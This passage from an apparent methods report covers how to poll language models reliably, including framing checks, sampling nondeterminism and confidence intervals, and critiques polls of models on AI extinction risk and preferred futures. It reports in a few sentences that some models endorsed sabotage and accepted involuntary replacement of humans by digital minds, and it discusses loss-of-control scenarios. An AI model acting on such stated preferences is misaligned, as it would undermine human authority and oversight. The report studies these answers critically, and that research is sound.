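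2. **Reversed options.** Offer any list in both orders, and offer percentage bands with different cut points. Count how many individual answers change. Combining the two orders makes answers steadier, but Ok and colleagues found that it did so partly by settling on the same wrong option each time, so a steadier answer need not be a more accurate one.
3. **An abstain option.** Run the question with and without "I can't estimate this". Report how often the model abstains, since leaving those answers out can change the result, as it did for Mahajan and colleagues.
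4. **The complement.** Ask for the probability that the event will happen and, separately, that it will not. The two should sum to 100%. This check matters even more for yes-or-no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions into yes-or-no form significantly changed models' answers. In English they leaned towards "no", according to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026).
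5. **Adding up.** Divide the future into outcomes that can't overlap and leave nothing out, such as "by 2030", "from 2031 to 2040" and "later or never". Ask about each one separately and check that the probabilities sum to 100%. A narrower event should also never get a higher probability than a wider one that includes it.

*QSTN* (2025) describes a toolkit that automates paraphrasing, reversing the options and removing a "don't know" option.

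Running more than one of these checks can reveal problems that a single check would miss. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that countries will sign a certain treaty by 2030, and ten paraphrases of the question produce answers between 27% and 34%. Suppose it also gives a 50% chance that they will *not* sign it. The second answer implies a 50% chance of signing, so the form of the question has moved the forecast by 20 points. Averaging the two forecasts gives 40%, which may be a better estimate than either, but anyone who reports the average should also report the gap.

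Some differences between versions will be due to chance, so a difference is evidence of a framing effect only if it is larger than the differences between repeated samples from a single version.

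## How much answers vary between draws and what averaging removes

A model may give contradictory answers to the same prompt. Averaging many answers greatly reduces this chance variation, but it doesn't remove variation from other sources, such as the wording of the prompt.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling, because the software picks each token at random. A small early difference can grow, since the model continues from what it has already written. If the reasoning in one draw begins with a past disaster and in another with a past success, the final answers may be far apart.

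Answers often still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software then always takes the most likely token. *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* describes a test in which researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request to a Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. The outputs matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

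The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to *batching*, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can control. Many people assume that the order changes because a chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but the lab got identical results when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip.

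These rounding differences usually change nothing. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of chips can also change reasoning models' answers and accuracy at temperature zero. In Kauk's poll, 60 of the 241 models answered through more than one hosting company, so hosting may explain some of the differences between runs.

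Operators can make a server's output repeatable in two steps, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). They can make the sampling repeatable by fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random generator, and the arithmetic repeatable by using software that gives the same result for any batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server program that offers both but runs about 34% slower on average as a result.

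A repeatable answer is still only one draw, so it can't show how evenly split the model was.

### Draws, wordings and models

If researchers ask several models for the probability of an event, using several wordings and several draws for each wording, the answers will differ for three reasons: the models differ, the wording affects each model's answers, and chance affects every draw.

For a single model, let σ_w be the standard deviation between wordings and σ_d the standard deviation between draws of one wording. If the researchers average R draws of each of W wordings, the variance of the error in that average is:

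σ_w²/W + σ_d²/(W × R)

Error here means the distance between an estimate and the model's average answer over all reasonable wordings. Say the standard deviation between wordings, σ_w, is 3 percentage points, and the standard deviation between draws of the same wording, σ_d, is 4. A single draw then has a typical error of √(9 + 16) = 5 points. Averaging a hundred draws of one wording reduces this to √(9 + 0.16), or about 3 points, and further draws barely help. Averaging ten draws of each of ten wordings, also a hundred draws in total, reduces it to √(0.9 + 0.16), or about 1 point.

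Averaging over more draws or wordings does not remove the differences between models, which are often what the poll is meant to measure. To estimate what models in general would answer, researchers need to poll more models, and extra models add less information if their errors are correlated.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, collected data that can separate the effect of wording from chance. Models played a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, which differed only in the letters that stood for the two actions and in their order. Three openly available models, including Gemma 4, answered each version 40 times per condition, and three commercial models answered it 10 times.

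In one set-up, Gemma 4 answered without reasoning and chose the action "Left" in 39.8% of 480 draws across 12 versions of the prompt. The share was 97.5% in three versions and 2.5% in another. For a choice between two actions, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share, so here it is 0.398 × 0.602 = 0.240. The variance between the 12 versions' shares is 0.146, or about 60% of the total. The other 40% comes from chance between draws, and averaging more draws of the same prompts reduces only that part.

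Reasoning made the draws more alike. In a symmetric version of the game, where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4 in the matching role picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 draws. Each prompt version therefore produced the same action every time, but each action came first in half the prompts, so each action's overall share was exactly 50%. Anyone who treated the draws as independent would report 50%, give or take 2.6 points, and might wrongly conclude that the model was choosing at random.

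### Yes-or-no answers and the button poll

In late April 2026, the blogger Tim Urban posted a thought experiment on X. Everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives, and if fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive. About 100,000 people voted, and a narrow majority chose blue.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, then asked 22 models the question 30 times each. Lenta.ru reported the results in *Большинство ИИ готовы уничтожить человечество ради себя. Это показал простой филосовский тест*. The table shows five of the models, with a 95% interval for how often each would choose blue if asked a very large number of times.

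| Model | Blue answers out of 30 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 89% to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29 | 83% to 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 27% to 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 49% to 81% |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 0% to 11% |

The usual textbook interval takes the observed share, p, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This fails for Grok 4, because a share of zero gives a standard error of zero and so implies certainty after only 30 draws. The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate, r, instead. It includes every r that satisfies:

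|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Solving for r, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 blue answers out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.667 + 0.064 ± 0.180)/1.128, or 49% to 81%. For no blue answers, the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/33.84, or 11%. Eight of the 22 models never chose blue, but any one of them could still choose it as often as about one time in nine.

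In the Claude results, the cooperation rate was 23.3 points higher for Opus 4.7 than for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but this difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the two models had the same rate, the best estimate of it would be 33 out of 60, or 55%. The standard error of the difference between two samples of 30 would then be √(0.55 × 0.45 × 2/30), or 12.8 points. The observed difference is 1.82 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

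The two versions may still differ. If their true rates were 43% and 67%, a researcher would need about 70 draws of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about 4.5 standard errors, which is far too large to explain by chance.

The 5% threshold is also too lenient for a pair that someone picks after seeing the results. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so some pairs would pass the threshold by luck even if all the models had the same rate.

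Researchers should report counts as well as percentages, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many answers were counted. In one published figure, GPT-5.5 Pro chose blue 11% of the time. Out of 30 answers, 3 would be 10% and 4 would be 13%, so some of its answers were probably invalid. For example, 3 out of 27 gives 11%.

Kulveit warned that models take an instruction to end with a one-word answer as a sign of a test and answer more mechanically. All 30 draws used a prompt with this instruction, so its effect would remain even after 3,000 draws, and no interval would account for it. Measuring the effect would require repeating the poll without the instruction and comparing the two sets of answers.

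A single vote is even weaker evidence. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* took one vote from each of four models. GPT-5.5 chose red in that poll and blue in another button poll by Opper. With only one vote from GPT-5.5 in each poll, nobody can tell whether its answer changed by chance or because the polls differed.

### Probabilities and the average of five runs

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves from run to run. Kauk asked each model for the probability of an AI catastrophe five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in the answers that reflects stable differences between these model-setting combinations:

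ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_d²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between combinations and σ_d² is the variance between runs of the same combination. For single runs, ρ was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.62), so nearly half of the variance came from chance differences between runs.

Averaging k runs leaves σ_b² alone and divides σ_d² by k. Substituting σ_d²/k into the definition and simplifying gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

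ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.54 and k = 5, this is 2.70/3.16 = 0.85, the figure Kauk reports for the average of five runs. The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of runs. Its last column gives the estimated standard deviation between models, based on the 4.6 percentage points Kauk found for five-run averages.

| Runs averaged | Intraclass correlation | Standard deviation between models |
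|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 0.85 | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 0.92 | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 0.96 | 4.3 points |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 4.3 points |

The first row matters for comparisons with people. Kauk compared the models' 4.6 points with a standard deviation of 23.0 points among AI researchers, and concluded that the researchers' answers varied five times as much. But averaging had removed most of the chance variation from the models' answers. The researchers' answers still contained all of it, because each researcher answered only once and might well give a different number if asked again the next week.

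Comparing single runs with single human answers is fairer. If the total variance of a single run is 1, the variance of a five-run average is 0.54 + 0.46/5 = 0.632. Undoing the averaging multiplies the standard deviation by √(1/0.632), or 1.26, which raises it from 4.6 points to about 5.8. The researchers' answers still varied about four times as much, so averaging explains only a small part of the gap.

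The 5.8 is approximate, because Kauk calculated the intraclass correlation over 648 model-setting combinations but the 4.6 points over 241 models, mostly at their default settings. On the same assumptions, repeated runs of one combination have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, so a single answer of 10% could easily have been 6% or 14%.

Even with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, the estimates might also change if the question were reworded. Every run used the same question, so if one model reacts strongly to a phrase in it, the reaction counts as a stable difference between models. The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. If the models' true estimates were half as far apart, the single-run correlation would fall from 0.54 to 0.23, even if each model's answers varied just as much between runs.

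When models picked the most likely cause of a catastrophe, all runs named the same cause in 72% of combinations. The disagreement in the rest was probably concentrated in some of the models. At default settings, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI, and if every combination had an independent 88% chance of naming it on each run, all five runs would agree only about 53% of the time, rather than 72%. The order of the options may also have caused some of the disagreement, because Kauk shuffled the four causes on every call.

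A model's consistency depends on what researchers measure. In tests by Kocielnik and colleagues, models' resistance to social pressure did not carry over between conversations, but the same models behaved almost identically each time on a test of stereotyped associations. Five runs may therefore be plenty for one question but far too few for another.

### A share of draws is not a forecast

If a model answers "yes" in 30% of draws, that share measures only how often this prompt produces the word "yes". It doesn't show that the model gives the event a 30% chance. Jhang likewise distinguishes how often an answer occurs from the probability that an event holds.

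The two numbers can differ even when a model answers sensibly. Suppose it reasons afresh in each draw, and its estimates average 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it answers "yes" whenever the estimate is above 50%, about 31% of draws will be "yes". If its reasoning were steadier, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the share would fall to about 5%. The average estimate is 45% in both cases, so the shares differ only because the reasoning is noisier in the first.

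Foster tested whether models told to choose between two letters with given probabilities would match those probabilities over repeated draws. It used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. Whenever one letter was likelier, even if its probability was only two thirds, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 draws. Across the six models, the share of draws for each letter missed its stated probability by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering.

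When models had a tool that supplied random numbers, their average error fell sharply, to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. That is close to the error chance alone would produce with that many draws. So the models could apply a probability correctly but couldn't generate the randomness themselves.

Gemma 4 balanced its choices when it could see its earlier ones. When the two letters were equally likely, all 48 of its sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each, whereas independent draws would produce an even split in only about 12. The spread of its choices therefore doesn't show how much separate conversations would vary. Anyone measuring variation between draws should start a new conversation for each one.

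Survey researchers encounter the gap between shares and probabilities when they use models in place of human respondents. They describe a person to the model, collect an answer, and treat repeated answers as a sample of what such people think. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions tend to repeat one answer, and that each further stage of post-training makes this worse. But the same models can describe the distribution of human answers accurately when asked for it directly, and using that description more than halved the error against real survey data.

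Counting draws is still the right way to measure what a model does, but to forecast an election it is better to ask the model for a probability in each draw and average the answers.

### How many draws to take and what to report

For a yes-or-no question, the number of draws needed depends on how precise the estimated share of yes answers must be. The table's figures come from the Wilson formula and apply to repeated draws of one prompt.

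| Draws | Margin of error if half the answers are "yes" | Highest plausible rate if none are "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±26 points | 28% |
| 30 | ±17 points | 11% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 4% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 1% |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many draws. Ten draws are enough to tell a model that nearly always answers "yes" from one that almost never does, but not to compare two models with middling rates. Measuring rare behaviour takes many more. To show that a model leaks a password in fewer than 1% of conversations, a tester would need about 380 conversations without a single leak.

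For a numerical answer, researchers can use a small pilot to work out how many draws the full study needs. If ten pilot draws have a standard deviation of s, the average of k draws will have a standard error of s/√k. With the standard deviation of 3.9 points estimated from Kauk's data, five draws give a standard error of 1.7 points, and about 15 bring it down to 1 point. Once the standard error is smaller than the likely effect of wording, it is more useful to try new wordings than to add draws of the same one.

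Cost is rarely a good reason to stop at one draw. Kauk's 3,330 calls cost about $35, or roughly a cent each, though long tasks in which a model uses tools can cost far more.

A published result should give the number of valid answers for each model, since some models can fail more often than others. Kauk received 3,220 valid answers, and 96% of the model-setting combinations gave a valid answer in all five runs. Readers also need the exact prompt, the date, the temperature and reasoning settings, the hosting company, and whether each draw began a new conversation. An average should come with the standard deviation between draws, and a share should come with its count and interval. A study that pools several wordings should also report each one separately, because a pooled share of 50% may come from wordings that each produced the same answer every time.

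## Polls of models about the future of AI

Researchers, companies and journalists have asked many models at once about the future of AI and published the answers as polls. In the largest one, Kauk asked how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, and the models answered about 10%. No event can yet confirm or refute that number, but researchers can examine where it comes from. A model's answer may be a forecast of what will happen, a statement of which future it prefers, or a summary of what experts think, and a headline about what "AI thinks" could describe any of these.

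### How Kauk ran the poll

Kauk started from OpenRouter's catalogue, which listed 452 entries on 5 November 2026. Removing duplicates and alternative versions left 344 models. Kauk then read every description and kept the general-purpose models, leaving out those for coding, role play, image generation and other special uses. The final sample was 241 models from 33 developers (17 American, 13 Chinese and 3 from elsewhere). The models were released between May 2023 and November 2026.

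Each model counts once, so an obscure model has as much weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. The median therefore describes the models in the catalogue and may differ from the answers people usually get.

The question came from the survey by Grace and colleagues. It asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each model had to reply in a fixed format with four parts, in this order:

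1. its best estimate, as a number between 0 and 1
2. the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval around that estimate
3. the most likely primary cause if the outcome occurred, chosen from a list of four
4. an explanation of at most 150 words

Kauk sent all this as a single message, with no system prompt and no web access, and ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to maximum effort. The main figures average each model's runs at its default setting, so they are fairly stable for this one wording.

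Almost no model refused. Of the 3,330 calls, 70 failed for technical reasons and only 40 produced a reply without a usable answer. But the format had no option to decline, and in tests by Schoenegger and colleagues, models withheld many forecasts when the prompt allowed it. Models might have withheld some of the 241 estimates if they had been given the choice.

### Agreement among models, division among researchers

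The table compares the models with the AI researchers who answered the same question.

| | 241 models, November 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' median is twice the researchers', but their mean is lower because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. A more informative comparison is the share of each group that put the risk at 10% or more, which was 47% for researchers, according to Grace and colleagues, and about half for models. Models hardly ever answered close to zero or far above 20%, as researchers often did.

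Two differences weaken the comparison. The researchers answered three years before the models, and a great deal happened in AI in between. The models also read more than the researchers' question. Kauk's message then described four causes of catastrophe, with examples such as bioterrorism, automated warfare and AIs that only appear to be under control, before the model wrote its estimate.

The list may have raised the models' estimates. When Grace and colleagues named loss of control in the question, the researchers' median was 10% rather than 5%. The models' median was also 10%, which may be a coincidence. Asking the same models again without the list would show how much it affects their estimates, and would cost a few dollars at Kauk's prices.

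### Which models gave higher estimates

More expensive models gave higher estimates of the risk. Kauk used price as a rough stand-in for capability and measured the relationship in *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 7% risk has odds of 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. With other features held constant, a tenfold increase in price multiplied the odds by 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.43).

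Excluding the extremes, prices ranged from about $0.03 to about $16 per million input tokens, a factor of roughly 530, or 2.7 tenfold steps. Multiplying the odds by 1.29 for each step roughly doubles them across the range. The typical risk estimate from models at the bottom of the range was 7.0%. Doubling the odds raises this to about 13%, close to Kauk's figure of 13.2% for the top of the range.

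Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, though their estimates were no higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026, the median release date, and 3.4 among those released later. Newer models also gave higher upper bounds, so each expressed more uncertainty even though their best estimates were closer together.

Chinese models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, with odds 1.25 times as high, which would turn 10% into about 12%. This result is shaky because when Kauk tested all three regions together, the differences in the estimate were not statistically significant (p = 0.069), although those in the upper bound were. Neither having public weights nor the amount of text a model could take in at once made a detectable difference.

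More reasoning barely changed the best estimate, but it widened the interval, mostly by raising the upper bound. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper bound was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning. Kauk describes this result and the one about price as associations. The reasoning result is more reliable because 168 models answered at two or more settings, so each could be compared with itself. The price result is harder to interpret because expensive models differ from cheap ones in many ways besides capability.

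When a model gives a wider forecast interval after thinking longer, it may have found dangers that a quick answer misses, or it may have listed more things that could go wrong, likely or not, because it wrote more. Nobody can check these intervals, so it is unknown whether the wider ones are better.

### Four causes and no "other"

At default settings, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, and 221 of the 241 models named it in most of their runs. Another 10% of answers named competitive pressure, for example between companies or armies. Only 1% named accidents within organisations, and almost none named deliberate misuse.

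The question favoured this result in two ways. First, part of the outcome was the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and losing control of AI is close to a description of that. Second, Kauk took the four causes from a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, and did not add an "other" option. None of the four quite covers people freely handing over their decisions to AI systems that work as intended, so a model that rated this the most likely route would have had to pick the nearest option.

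An "other" option would probably not have changed the ranking. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers to rate eleven worrying scenarios and let them add one of their own, but only 115 did. Three quarters of those 115, however, thought their own scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, so a poll without an "other" option can miss concerns that some respondents take seriously.

A model can also choose an option while objecting to the options it was given. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI that puts multiple-choice questions to 20 models. When asked what it would do about a murderous government, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing. It explained that the options were too limited and that its choice was not a recommendation. A tally would count this answer as a vote for inaction. Kauk's format allowed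 similar objections in the explanation, but the percentages for the four causes can't show them.

### Where the 10% may come from

Kauk considers it unlikely that the models reached their estimates independently, and suggests that the estimates reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. This would explain why models agree when researchers, who each give their own opinion, don't. A model trained on thousands of opinions may give an estimate near their middle, and 241 models trained on much the same opinions would then give similar estimates.

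The published figures are in the right region, though they vary a lot. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people with a strong forecasting record put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, AI experts at 3%, and specialists in existential risk at 4.75%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has put the danger at 10% to 20%.

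More than half of the models gave answers above the researchers' median of 5%, and at least 95% of them gave answers below the researchers' mean of 16.2%, so they were not simply repeating the survey's result for this question. But models learn from what people write, and numbers that appear more often in the training text have more influence. People who think the risk is zero have less reason to write about it, which might be why so few models answered near zero.

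The models' explanations are weaker evidence for this account than they seem. Kauk found that 18% of them mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or similar terms, but this figure came from a keyword search. The search would count "researchers may fail to solve the problem", which reports nobody's estimate, and would miss a model that borrowed a published figure without saying so. The format also put the explanation last, so a model with reasoning switched off wrote its number before giving any reasons. Models with reasoning switched on may have discussed published estimates first, but Kauk did not analyse that text.

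A second influence is post-training, which may push models from different developers towards the same measured tone. It can also change a model's answers on matters of opinion. In The Decoder's ten runs of the CivAI demonstration, two newer Grok models always chose Elon Musk, who leads the company that makes them, as their favourite person from a list of five, while the older Grok-3 preferred Gandhi.

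Newer models may agree more closely because companies use similar post-training or because the models share a growing stock of training text. Kauk's data can't separate these explanations. Chance variation between runs can't explain much of the change. Its standard deviation is roughly 4 points, which adds only about 3 to the variance of a five-run average, while the variance between models fell from 30 to 12. Post-training alone also doesn't explain why the models settled near 10% rather than, say, 3%.

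Kauk also raises the possibility that capable models are beginning to understand what they can do and that their estimates partly rest on this. The best support for this is that expensive models give higher estimates. Kauk says that the closer agreement and wider intervals of newer models would also fit this explanation, but that none of these findings shows that it is true.

The release dates are evidence against the idea that models give higher estimates because they know how capable they are. At any given price, a model from late 2026 can do far more than one from 2024, so if the idea were right, newer models should give higher estimates at the same price. The odds rose by only 6% a year, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8% to a rise of 22%. In Variengien's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 also rated their own general ability about the same, so Fable can't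 be raising its estimate because it knows it is unusually capable.

Expensive models may give higher numbers because they retain more specialist writing about AI risk. They tend to be large, and large models retain more of the text that appears rarely in training, which would include this writing. In the 2022 study, specialists in existential risk gave much higher figures than general forecasters. Published opinion and similar later training can together explain all of Kauk's results without assuming that models have insight into their own powers.

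### How to separate the explanations

Kauk suggests testing whether the risks models state track measured capabilities, and whether they persist when developers withhold published estimates from the training text. Withholding the estimates would mean retraining a large model from scratch. Training a model that has had only pre-training on additional text is much cheaper.

Suppose researchers make two copies of such a model and continue training each on invented news stories about an expert survey. The stories are the same except that the survey's median is 2% for one copy and 40% for the other. If the models repeat published opinion, the two copies should give very different estimates. The researchers then give both copies the same post-training. If post-training narrows the range of answers, the gap between the copies should shrink.

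To test whether a model's estimate reflects its own capabilities, the researchers would train a third copy to be much better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, using exercises that never discuss risk. If the copy's estimate rises, it may reflect the new skills. They would also need to train a fourth copy just as intensively in something harmless, since any further training might shift the answer. They should also tell an unchanged copy about the third copy's new skills and ask it the same question. If the unchanged copy's estimate rises just as much, the result shows only that models associate hacking skill with danger.

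This would show that published numbers can change a model's estimate, but not how much existing numbers have changed it. Invented stories seen at the end of training may have a stronger effect than real ones scattered throughout it. Varying the number of stories would give some idea of the size of the effect.

Researchers could run a simpler test, without any training, by asking the same 241 models a question about AI that is as speculative as Kauk's but has no published estimates. If models agree on extinction because their training data contains similar estimates, their answers to the new question should vary much more. If the answers are just as close, published estimates are probably not the main cause, and a tendency to give cautious, low percentages becomes a more likely explanation.

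### Forecast, preference or summary

The press often reports chatbots' answers as AI's opinion of the future when they are neither forecasts nor opinions. In September 2026 Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok how AI could lead to human extinction. News sites in several countries picked up the results. HotNews.ro's *Am întrebat inteligența artificială cum ar putea ucide omenirea* introduces them as the chatbots' own vision of the end of civilisation.

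The chatbots received different instructions, which HotNews.ro reports ran to 230 words. According to the summary in Digi24's *Ce a răspuns IA, după ce a fost întrebată*, they had to identify the most frequently mentioned scenarios, rank them from least to most plausible "on the basis of the best available expert analysis" (in translation), and explain why experts consider each one more or less plausible than the others. The task was therefore a literature review, and a chatbot that disagreed with the experts would have had to leave out its own view.

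ChatGPT and Gemini ranked the conscious killer robot of science fiction as least likely, and both attributed this judgement to experts. The Greek news site Sofokleous10 reports that all four models said many experts regard human misuse of AI as a more immediate threat than AI itself. Gemini ranked loss of control as the most likely catastrophe, and Claude said this could happen gradually, as AI takes on a larger part in economic, political and military decisions.

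Misuse comes up often in these replies, though almost no model in Kauk's poll chose it. A model could consistently give both answers, because a threat can be more immediate without being the most likely cause of extinction.

A model may answer a question addressed to "you" by summarising other people's work instead of speaking for itself. In the newspaper column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg told Gemini that people worry "you're going to kill us all" and asked how that would work. Gemini gave four categories of risk that it said researchers and theorists focus on, though it hadn't been asked for their views. Some of the numerical answers in Kauk's poll may also be summaries of this kind.

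Other polls cover models' preferences about the future. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) gave models questions about running a leading AI company, spending charitable money and choosing between long-term futures. Gundlach calls the work exploratory; it took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run. Gundlach has not yet tested how consistent the answers are when the questions change.

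The models' preferences were surprisingly similar. They were relatively comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, sometimes even when the change was involuntary. They generally accepted that people would give up decisions to AI in return for large enough gains in welfare, though they differed on how large. They mostly rejected bargains with AIs that had escaped control, and preferred a world with several centres of power to one dominated by a single AI. They disagreed more about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. Some endorsed sabotage to stop what they saw as a threat from AI.

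A model's forecast can differ from its preference. For example, it may favour a world with several centres of power and still expect one AI to dominate. But preferences could influence a forecast when the question contains a value judgement. Kauk's question treats "severe disempowerment" as a catastrophe. A model that sees nothing wrong with people handing decisions to AI for a large gain in welfare might not count this as disempowerment, and so might give a lower estimate than a person who expects the same events.

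It is unclear whether these answers are preferences in any strong sense. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) proposes a test of whether an AI cares about its own welfare, which requires its choices to be consistent and to respond to how much is at stake. Gundlach found that models choose a loss of human control only when the welfare gains are large. This looks like a response to the stakes, though a model could reproduce the same pattern from human writing about ethics. The stated preferences matter in practice either way. Gundlach worries that models will influence people through advice, and Slama and colleagues found that stated preferences do predict what models say when they give advice.

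Qualia Garden asks both models and people to rate statements on an agree-or-disagree scale. The shared scale makes the two groups easy to compare, but it doesn't give probabilities. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% may both disagree that AI will wipe out humanity. Depending on the statement, agreement can also express a hope or a value rather than an expectation.

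The table shows what each poll asked for and what could be used to check the answers.

| Poll | What it asked for | Kind of answer | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauk | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Forecast | None until the outcome is known |
| Gundlach | Choices between futures and policies | Preference | The model's later advice and decisions |
| Business Insider | Scenarios ranked by expert analysis | Summary | What experts have published |
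| Qualia Garden | Agreement with statements | Attitude | Depends on the statement |

A summary of what experts think is the easiest of these answers to check, and it gives the least information about the model. A survey of experts is a better source for their views.

### Asking models about their successors

Models might be better at forecasting the next generation of models than the fate of humanity, because the question is narrower and the answer is known within months. However, the closest examples of such polls record models' preferences, which cannot be scored as forecasts.

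*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models which traits they would want more or less of if they could modify themselves. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards and returns to after a disturbance. If friendliness is one, a mostly friendly AI would correct its own flaws as it designed its successors. The models' answers are relevant because an AI that wants to be friendlier might build a friendlier successor, but a model that reports this wish has not predicted what its successor will be like.

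In *Investigating gaps between LLM psychology and desired psychology*, two open models, Gemma and Qwen, scored themselves and then gave the scores and reasoning they would want their future selves to give. Qwen's preferred answers were more altruistic than those of a "helpful" control, and Gemma's were less altruistic. These answers are also preferences rather than predictions. The experimenter then used them as training data to make the successor's answers match them, so the successor's answers can't test the original model's foresight.

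Questions that can be scored are easy to write. A researcher could ask Claude Haiku 5.5 what its successor will score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or how often it will refuse harmless requests, and check the answers once the successor is released. As with any self-prediction, other models should answer the same questions. A rival company's model may predict the next Haiku just as well, since both would be extrapolating from public trends.

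### How a poll can measure its own echo

Kauk recommends repeating the poll as new models appear, to see whether their estimate shifts. But publishing a poll adds to the text that later models learn from. If that text often puts the risk from AI at 10%, a model trained to predict that text will tend to answer 10%. The next poll then reports 10% as the view of AI systems, and that report also becomes training text.

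Kauk's paper is unusually well suited to this because its title states the number and Kauk has published the raw replies on GitHub. Publishing them is good scientific practice, but it also puts more than 3,000 short arguments, most of them for a risk of around 10%, where developers can collect them. Models also help to produce the polls. Claude Opus 5.5 assisted with the writing and analysis of Kauk's paper, and Astra, an OpenAI model, refined the wording of Gundlach's questions.

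A simple formula shows what the echo could do to a series of polls. Suppose each new generation of models gives weight *w* to the last published result and the rest to everything else it has read:

next result = w × last result + (1 − w) × everything else

Suppose *w* is 0.6, the last result was 10%, and something then happens that makes the rest of the text point to 20%. The next poll gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14%, and the two after it give 16.4% and 17.8%. A reader would think AI systems were becoming steadily more worried, although the evidence changed only once. If nothing had happened, the polls would have stayed at 10%, and their stability would have looked like confirmation of that figure.

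The echo also creates agreement. If models differ only in the "everything else" part, giving weight *w* to a shared figure reduces the spread between them by the same proportion. The standard deviation in Kauk's poll fell by 38% from older models to newer ones. The same fall would occur if older models gave no weight to a shared figure and newer ones gave it a weight of 38%, even if the models' judgement had not improved. That figure couldn't have come from Kauk's poll, which did not exist yet, but many were available from human surveys and interviews.

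Those human figures may be based on little evidence. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. News stories that repeat the guess, and models trained on those stories that repeat it again, add no evidence for it.

The same process can occur within a single conversation. In a debate that Opper staged between six models, Kimi K2.5 first put the risk of human extinction at 25%, then lowered it to 10% after reading the other models' arguments. It cited Claude's point that extinction is a high bar because people live all over the world, and the expert surveys that Grok and Gemini had mentioned. Anyone can assess Claude's argument, but Kimi had probably already seen the surveys in training, so it was probably counting the same evidence twice.

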